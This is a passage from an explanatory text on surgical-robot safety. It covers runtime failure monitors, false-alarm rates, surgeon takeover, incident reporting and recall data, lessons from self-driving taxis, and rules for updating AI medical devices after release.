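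If engineers know the most a change can add to the scores, they can raise the threshold by that amount, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does for changes in control policies. If smoke adds at most 1.5, raising the threshold to 5.7 restores the 20% guarantee, but the monitor will miss more failures in clear conditions.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, changes the threshold during use. After each successful run, the program updates the α in the formula:

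new α = α + γ(target − e)

Here e is 1 if the run raised a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, a false alarm lowers α by 0.0095, which raises the threshold, and a run without one raises α by 0.0005. These changes balance when one successful run in 20 raises an alarm. Over many runs, the false-alarm rate therefore approaches 5% however conditions change.

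This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for surgery. It allows many errors before the threshold adjusts, and it doesn't cover missed failures. After a series of false alarms, the monitor becomes less sensitive just when the robot is in unfamiliar conditions. The program also needs to be told whether each alarm was false, but if a surgeon takes over, nobody finds out whether the policy would have succeeded.

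### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot fails at one task in 1,000. A monitor catches 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of successful tasks. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 tasks.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks that fail | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 sound tasks | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 999 (about 91%) are false. With the rates that Huang and colleagues measured, 96% would be false. The proportion of false alarms rises as the robot becomes more reliable. If only one task in 10,000 failed, 99% of the first monitor's alarms would be false.

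This problem is hard to see in laboratory tests because so many of the runs fail. In a test where half the runs fail, the same monitor's alarms would be right 99% of the time. When only one task in 1,000 fails, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 1,050 for even half of the alarms to be correct. They would need more than 1,000 successful calibration runs to guarantee that rate with conformal prediction.

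People learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. If a surgeon did the same with this monitor, they would respond to about one alarm in 11, and most of the failures it detected would continue. Hospital staff already face this problem. A 2013 review by Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk reported that 72% to 99% of clinical alarms were false.

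Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms, but it can also make them miss more failures. When Huang and colleagues required alarms from both the wrist camera and the fixed camera, they had no false alarms in 80 successful runs, but the detection rate fell to 45.6%.

A better solution is to match the response to the reliability of the alarm. If the robot only pauses for a second and checks again, the 999 false alarms add less than 17 minutes over 100,000 tasks, and the robot needs to alert the surgeon only when an alarm persists. This works when a pause is harmless, which isn't always true in surgery. The robot can log weaker signs, such as a safety filter intervening more often than before, so that the maker can look for slow decline across many machines.

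### Handing control to a person

The best evidence on how quickly people regain control comes from automated driving. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers take longer when they are doing something else. Steering steadily again also takes longer than taking hold of the wheel, and drivers in a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues needed about 35 to 40 seconds to do it.

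A surgeon may react faster than these drivers when watching closely with both hands on the controls, and slower when supervising several robots. If the alarm comes 0.98 seconds after a failure begins and the surgeon needs another 2.7 seconds to take control, an instrument that keeps moving at 20 mm/s travels 74 mm in that time. The robot therefore has to reach a safe state by itself and hold it until the surgeon is ready.

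Surgeons need information before they can act safely, such as which step the robot had reached, what each instrument is holding and what caused the alarm. If the instruments have turned since the surgeon last controlled them, the hand controllers may have to be realigned first. User tests with planted errors can show how long surgeons take to make the first correct movement.

Stopping a robot safely takes more than halting its movement. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to stop while carrying a mug. It needs a suitable surface to put the mug on, and something must check that the area is clear and the mug is stable before the robot continues. For a surgical robot, the equivalent might be keeping a clamp closed on a blood vessel while every other instrument stays still.

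Some robots can recover from failures without help. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a real robot packed reels and followed a predefined recovery routine after an alarm. In 40 trials, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures with no false triggers, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. Retrying is less suitable in surgery when the first attempt may have torn tissue.

Engineers also have to decide when the robot may start again. *RoboAssist* (2026) describes a humanoid that hands instruments to a surgeon. A separate supervisor program reads the robot's joint sensors and can override every other controller. Once the supervisor stops the robot, the robot stays stopped until someone outside the system explicitly resets it. This prevents the robot from alternating between stopping and moving when a score hovers near its threshold.

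### When the monitor fails too

If a policy fails once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor independently misses 5% of failures, one task in 20,000 contains an undetected failure. If one failure in five instead comes from a fault that also disables the monitor, and the monitor still misses 5% of the rest, it misses 24% of failures overall. The undetected failure rate then rises to about one task in 4,200.

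A monitor is likely to have the same faults as the policy when they share components. Huang and colleagues' monitor and policy use the same network to turn images into features, so if this network can't distinguish a thread from its background, neither the policy nor the monitor can. SAFE depends on the policy even more, because its only input is the policy's internal activity.

A frozen camera image can mislead both a robot's policy and the monitor checking it, because the old picture looks normal and the policy keeps acting on it. Huang and colleagues' monitor caught nine of ten such failures by detecting that the image didn't change as the robot's commands implied it should. None of the seven other kinds of monitor they tested caught more than three. A few lines of ordinary code could catch this fault without a neural network by checking whether successive images are identical.

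Monitors can also crash or fall behind. A common protection is a watchdog timer, which triggers the safe response if the monitor fails to send it a message at regular intervals, say every 0.1 seconds. The timer should run on separate hardware, since a power or processor fault could otherwise stop both. Engineers can test these protections by freezing a camera, delaying messages and shutting down the monitor during a run, first one at a time and then in combination.

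## Reporting harm, detecting decline and changing the software after release

A runtime monitor checks one robot during one task. It can't show that a type of cable tends to break after 40 operations, or that a neural network has become less accurate at hospitals with a new endoscope. Makers and regulators have to combine records from many robots to find problems like these, and then correct the robots without adding new faults.

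### Who has to report what

American and European law both require manufacturers to report serious harm to a regulator. The deadline runs from the day the manufacturer learns of the event, which may be long after the operation. The American deadlines below come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, RAPS, and CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rules, *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?* The European deadlines come from Article 87 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, *Reporting of serious incidents and field safety corrective actions* (2017).

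| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US maker | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 days |
| US maker | Events that call for urgent action to protect the public | FDA | 5 working days |
| US importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and maker | 30 days |
| US hospital | Deaths | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
| US hospital | Serious injuries | Maker | 10 working days |
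| EU maker | Serious threats to public health | National regulator | 2 days |
| EU maker | Deaths and unexpected serious declines in health | National regulator | 10 days |
| EU maker | Other serious incidents | National regulator | 15 days |

In the United States, a malfunction counts as dangerous if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The European definition of a serious incident also includes events that might have caused serious harm but didn't. A European maker that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must report it anyway. The earlier European rules allowed 30 days for reporting, according to Arena's *Preparing for Europe's Evolving Medical Device Regulation*.

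American hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and individual surgeons have no legal duty to report anything. Some European countries require more of hospitals. In Norway, for example, health facilities must also report serious incidents, according to *How to report a serious incident* by NoMA, the national regulator.

The two systems differ most in how they treat slow decline. European makers also have to report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on medical AI that changes after release, gradual decline isn't a reportable event in the United States. A network that finds the cystic duct a little less often each month may therefore go unreported there until someone is hurt.

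### Reports about surgical robots

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used language-processing software to extract every report about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013 and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, covering 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period.

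The table shows the main kinds of malfunction. A report can appear in more than one row.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or a damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| An instrument moved by itself, stuck or did not respond | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| The system reported an error | 536 | 23 | 1 |
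| The video failed or blurred | 275 | 18 | 0 |

System errors and video problems caused relatively few injuries but most of the interruptions. They accounted for 59% of the cases in which the team switched from the robot to another technique. The robot's safety checks raise system errors when they detect a fault the robot can't correct, so some of the interruptions happened because those checks worked as intended.

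Most of the deaths may have been unrelated to the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports filed up to 2012. The people who filed them attributed half of the deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by staff, and 31% of the reports gave no usable cause. By contrast, 62% of the 410 injury reports involved a device malfunction.

More recent studies are narrower. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review from July 2026, still relies on Alemzadeh and colleagues for its overall figures. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* found 8,364 reports about orthopaedic robotic equipment from 2017 to 2021, of which 587 mentioned hip replacement. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* sorted 4,568 da Vinci reports from 2013 to 2023 and classed 46% as involving patient harm.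 Those reports must be a selection, because Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 for surgical robots in 2013 alone, so the percentage is weak evidence about the robot itself.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

Dividing 10,624 reports by 1.75 million operations gives about 0.6%, but this is a lower bound. Individual hospitals that published their own records reported malfunctions in 3% of operations on average, compared with 0.46% in MAUDE. Hospitals may define a malfunction more broadly, but a sixfold difference suggests that many malfunctions never reach the database.

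The share of incidents that gets reported also changes over time. There were about 550 reports per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011, and about 1,000 in 2013, while the rate of injuries and deaths barely changed. Alemzadeh and colleagues point out that the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and that the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013. The near doubling in total reports may therefore mainly reflect changes in reporting rather than an increase in danger.

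Reports about AI devices have more gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to 823 devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, account for 594 of them. This may mean only that their makers are unusually careful about reporting. None of the reports gives the location of the event, and 32% lack its date. Two record a death, but in both the family or the maker said the device wasn't involved.

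A report also records a malfunction, an injury or a death, with no field for the failures typical of a neural network, such as poor results in one group of patients. If a network misses the duct in patients with scarring, each miss looks like an isolated error, and the surgeon may not realise the network was at fault.

### TruDi and the recalls of AI devices

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation into TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to the version republished by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before its maker added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 from then until November 2025. At least ten people were injured, and most of these reports allege that the system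 showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury. The reports aren't enough to establish whether the AI caused injuries. They rose from under three a year to about 25, but Reuters gives no figures for use, and if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would be unchanged. To attribute the injuries to the AI, investigators would need logs showing what the software displayed and where the instrument actually was.

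Recalls are firmer evidence, because a maker has to acknowledge a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices. Of these events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

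Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, are less certain about the benefit of clinical studies. They found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrowed when the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

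Ren and colleagues also found that makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, as robots do, compared with 2.1% of those consisting of software alone. The hardware can be the reason for a recall, so the difference doesn't show that AI is more dangerous in a machine. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no problem reports in either MAUDE or the safety notices of 18 European countries, so public reports would have given no warning of about half the recalls.

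### Registries and robot logs

A registry records every operation of a certain kind, whether or not anything goes wrong, so it supplies the total number of operations, which MAUDE lacks. In the best-known success, registries in Australia and Britain showed that an artificial hip, the DePuy ASR, was failing unusually often, with surgeons having to replace about 13% of one version within five years. Each hospital had seen too few failures to recognise the pattern. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000.

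A registry could do the same for a surgical robot if hospitals recorded which software version each operation used. It would still be slow, since some complications take years to appear.

The robot's logs are available immediately. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) suggests logging the model's inputs and outputs, the time, the user's actions, the software version and the surroundings. For the instrument approaching tissue, the log could also record every intervention by the braking filter. If the filter used to intervene twice per operation and now intervenes six times, the policy or its surroundings have changed, even if no patient has been harmed.

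Logs also record how people use a machine. If clinicians often override a model that seems to be performing normally, the draft recommends finding out why. A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, because the robot may have improved or surgeons may have stopped checking it.

### A control chart

A control chart separates a real change from the ordinary variation between months. Suppose surgeons carry out 500 operations a month with a robot and have to take over unexpectedly in 2% of them. The expected number is 10 a month, with a standard deviation of

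√(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1

A common upper limit is three standard deviations above the expected number:

10 + 3 × 3.1 ≈ 19.4

The maker therefore investigates any month with 20 or more takeovers. If nothing has changed, that happens in about 0.3% of months. If the takeover rate doubles to 4%, each month has roughly an even chance of reaching 20, so the maker usually finds out within a few months. If the rate rises only to 3%, the chance is about 12% a month, and the maker takes eight months on average to notice. By then, surgeons will have taken over about 40 more times than expected.

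Adding up small excesses detects slow decline sooner. A cumulative sum chart might subtract 12.5 from each month's takeovers, add the result to a running total, and reset the total to 0 whenever it becomes negative. With 15, 14, 16, 15 and 17 takeovers in five months, the total rises to 2.5, 4, 7.5, 10 and 14.5. If the limit is 12, the chart signals in the fifth month, although no month reached 20 takeovers. Engineers choose the limit by simulating a robot that hasn't changed and checking how often the chart raises a false alarm.

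A chart for the whole fleet can hide a problem at one hospital. If 50 hospitals each carry out ten operations a month and the takeover rate at one of them jumps from 2% to 20%, the expected total rises by only 1.8 takeovers a month. The maker could draw a separate chart for each hospital, but with a monthly false-alarm rate of 0.3% per chart, 50 charts would produce at least one false alarm in 14% of months. A hospital that starts taking harder cases will also have more takeovers even if the robot hasn't changed, so a fair chart compares the number of takeovers with the sum of the patients' predicted risks.

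### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Takeovers appear in the log immediately, but complications appear later. Suppose the complication rate has also doubled, from 10 a month to 20, and hospitals have so far recorded 40% of the complications from last month's operations. The chart shows 8, which looks better than the usual 10. The maker has to compare last month's count with the counts for earlier months at the same stage of reporting, or wait for complete records while more patients have operations.

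Hospitals never learn what happened to some patients, and those patients may differ from the rest. For example, patients with complications may go to a different hospital. If hospitals follow up 400 of 500 patients and find 8 complications, the observed rate is 2%. If the rate among the 100 missing patients is 6%, there were 14 complications in total, and the true rate is 2.8%. Collecting data on more patients doesn't correct this error if hospitals keep losing track of the same kind of patient.

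A maker can avoid waiting for outcomes by testing whether the inputs have changed, for example by comparing the brightness of this month's images with that of the training images. However, a new lamp may change every image without affecting the robot's movements. The maker can use the test results to decide which recordings surgeons should review first.

### The dispute over existing controls

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued in September, asks makers, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in use. The request, which has no legal force, covers which measures and data sources people use, what triggers a closer investigation, how they divide the work between automatic checks and human experts, and how users' behaviour affects a device over time. The agency wanted methods that hospitals already use on a large scale, rather than proposals.

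Trade groups replied that the FDA needs no new system. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Advanced Medical Technology Association and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association both pointed to quality-system rules that already require every maker to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said manufacturers already analyse device logs and complaints. The American Hospital Association disagreed in part. It wants the FDA's reporting form to cover risks specific to AI, because the present categories of malfunction, injury and death don't describe them.

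The trade groups are right that a separate system for AI would duplicate much of what makers already do. But a general duty to collect feedback doesn't specify which quantity to track or how large a decline should prompt action. Complaints are also a poor way to detect errors that users can't see. RAPS notes that complaint and feedback handling is among the most common problems in FDA inspections under the revised quality-system rules, so makers don't always carry out even their existing duties well.

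The FDA may also lack the people to analyse more data. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's main technical units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A spokesperson said the agency continues to recruit and holds AI devices to the same standards as any other product.

Congress told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal authority to monitor AI devices after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

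### What self-driving cars show

Driverless taxis are the best-measured robots in public use. Their operators know how far each car has driven, and the cars' sensors record every collision. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the taxi company Waymo published a study of 56.7 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January of that year. They compared the cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

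Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury. The second figure is based on few crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%. In Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was 91%.

The comparison isn't perfect, partly because Waymo's employees carried it out. The human crash rates come from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many. The miles were on city streets rather than motorways, and Waymo changed the software during the period. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. In a study with Waymo, Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the insurer Swiss Re (2024) found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers.

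These results are strong evidence about injuries but not yet about deaths. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Even 127 million miles is less than half the distance needed to show that a fleet with no deaths is at least as safe as human drivers.

A fleet of cars can have a good average safety record and still have a serious fault. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, in some cases after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents didn't affect the injury rate. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December by sending them another software update.

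Robots that run the same software can also fail in the same way. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software incorrectly predicted how it would move. A fault in a surgical policy could likewise appear on the same day in every hospital that uses the policy, whereas one surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients.

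### Crash reports and the Cruise case

Since 2021, an order from the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives a company five days to report a crash in which someone dies or needs hospital treatment, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The rule applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies report less serious crashes of fully automated cars once a month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA publishes the reports but doesn't collect the miles driven, so, as with MAUDE, readers can't calculate a rate from the reports alone.

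The system also depends on companies giving full accounts of what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

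Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. According to a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, Cruise staff tried to show regulators the full video but didn't mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection interrupted some showings. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then recalled 950 cars and later paid NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million. In November 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000.

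Reporting on surgical robots has the same weakness. Makers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, and the maker normally also holds the logs. If regulators received the original recording of each serious incident, they could check the maker's account against it.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Once a maker has found a fault, it has to change the robot. Each change invalidates some of the evidence gathered earlier.

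| Change | Evidence to produce again | Evidence that can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the policy | Proofs about the network or the closed loop, alarm thresholds, tests of the policy | The proof for a safety filter that allows for any command |
| Fitting a heavier instrument | The filter's proof if braking is weaker, bench tests | Proofs about the network's outputs alone |
| Moving the network to another chip | Timing tests, proofs that hold by a narrow margin | Clinical results, if the outputs match |

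A proof about a neural network applies to one set of weights, so a retrained network has to be verified again, though not always from scratch. Shubham Ugare and colleagues (2023) saved the case splits a verifier had used for one network and reused them for slightly altered versions. This made verification 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. The speedup depends on the new network resembling the old one.

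The filter's proof still holds after retraining, but the robot may become less useful. If the new policy approaches tissue faster, the filter will intervene more often, and the robot may get stuck in operations that the old policy could finish.

### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a maker that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which could take longer than retraining a neural network. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe certain changes in the original application and then make them without applying again. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA proposed the idea in 2019, Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the agency published its current guidance for AI devices in August 2025. The Maestro robot's second clearance includes such a plan and allows some kinds of retraining.

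The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. Take a camera arm that follows a surgical tool, using a network that finds the tool's tip in the video:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The maker might propose to retrain the network on video from new hospitals, with the same inputs, outputs and intended use.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the network, test it and install it. It might require the network to place the tip within 3 mm in at least 95% of test frames from every hospital, and to do no worse than the authorised version for any type of tool.
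3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Retraining on a new type of endoscope might reduce accuracy on the old one, for example.

If a retrained network fails the test, the maker can't release it under the plan. A change outside the description, such as letting the same network guide a cutting instrument, needs a new application no matter how well the network performs.

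The FDA approves the method in advance but doesn't normally review each new version, so a weak test can let through a series of bad updates. Repeated attempts increase the risk that a bad version passes. If each unacceptable network has a 5% chance of passing and the maker tries 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts on the same test data or requires fresh data for each. It should also compare each version with the one the FDA authorised, since small losses between successive versions can add up.

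### Testing, releasing and reversing an update

Before releasing an update, engineers run regression tests, which repeat old tests to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. They have to compare individual cases as well as averages, because an update can reduce the total number of failures and still introduce new ones. For example, if the old network fails on 50 of 1,000 recorded cases and the new one fails on 40, the new one may have fixed 35 failures and introduced 25. Surgeons should look at those 25 before anyone accepts the update. Engineers also have to repeat simulated and bench tests for a policy that moves instruments, because recorded cases aren't enough to test it.

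The maker can then release the update in stages. IMDRF recommends considering a phased release across several sites, since patients, working habits and equipment differ from those in the tests. A first stage finds common faults but few rare ones. If 5% of the 500 monthly operations use the new version, a fault that occurs in one operation in ten has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in the first month's 25 operations. A fault that occurs in one operation in 100 has only a 22% chance. Before each stage, the maker should decide what result would stop the release.

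If the update causes problems, the hospital can roll back to the previous version. The robot has to keep a working copy of that version, with matching settings and alarm thresholds, and it should switch only between operations. But if the maker updated the network because conditions had changed, the old version may be no safer than the new one.

In American law, a recall can be a repair, a new warning or a software update, so a hospital doesn't always have to send the robot back. A maker that acts to reduce a risk to health generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days. The FDA numbers recalls in the opposite order from devices, so class I recalls cover the most serious risks. In the study of 950 AI devices, Lee and colleagues found that makers had not completed 59% of the recalls by November 2024, and that 20 had been open for more than three years.

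### European and international rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to monitor medical devices after sale. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds a monitoring duty for high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in a device that a notified body must assess. The maker must write a monitoring plan, then actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. It may combine this with the monitoring it already does under the device rules.

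Under the 2024 text, the new duty won't apply to AI in products such as medical devices until August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Makers have reason to want clarity about how the two laws fit together. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a 2026 review, found that responsibilities in clinical studies of AI devices are already unclear because several regulations apply at once.

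The AI Act also has an equivalent of the American change plan. If the maker describes a change in advance and the notified body assesses it with the original system, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment.

IMDRF's draft of April 2026 is meant to give regulators in different countries a common description of this work. It isn't law, and each country can choose how much of it to adopt. IMDRF recommends that makers choose performance measures before release, break them down by patient group and hospital, and set thresholds that trigger an investigation or an update. It also recommends keeping a record of every software version so that engineers can trace a failure to its cause, and planning how to withdraw a device at the end of its life.

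The draft also acknowledges that the manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring, but the hospital often has the data. The manufacturer can count its robot's error messages remotely, but usually only the hospital knows whether the patient came back with an infection. The two therefore have to agree on who collects which outcomes and how soon. The forum says its recommendations may not be enough for autonomous devices and those that keep learning in use.
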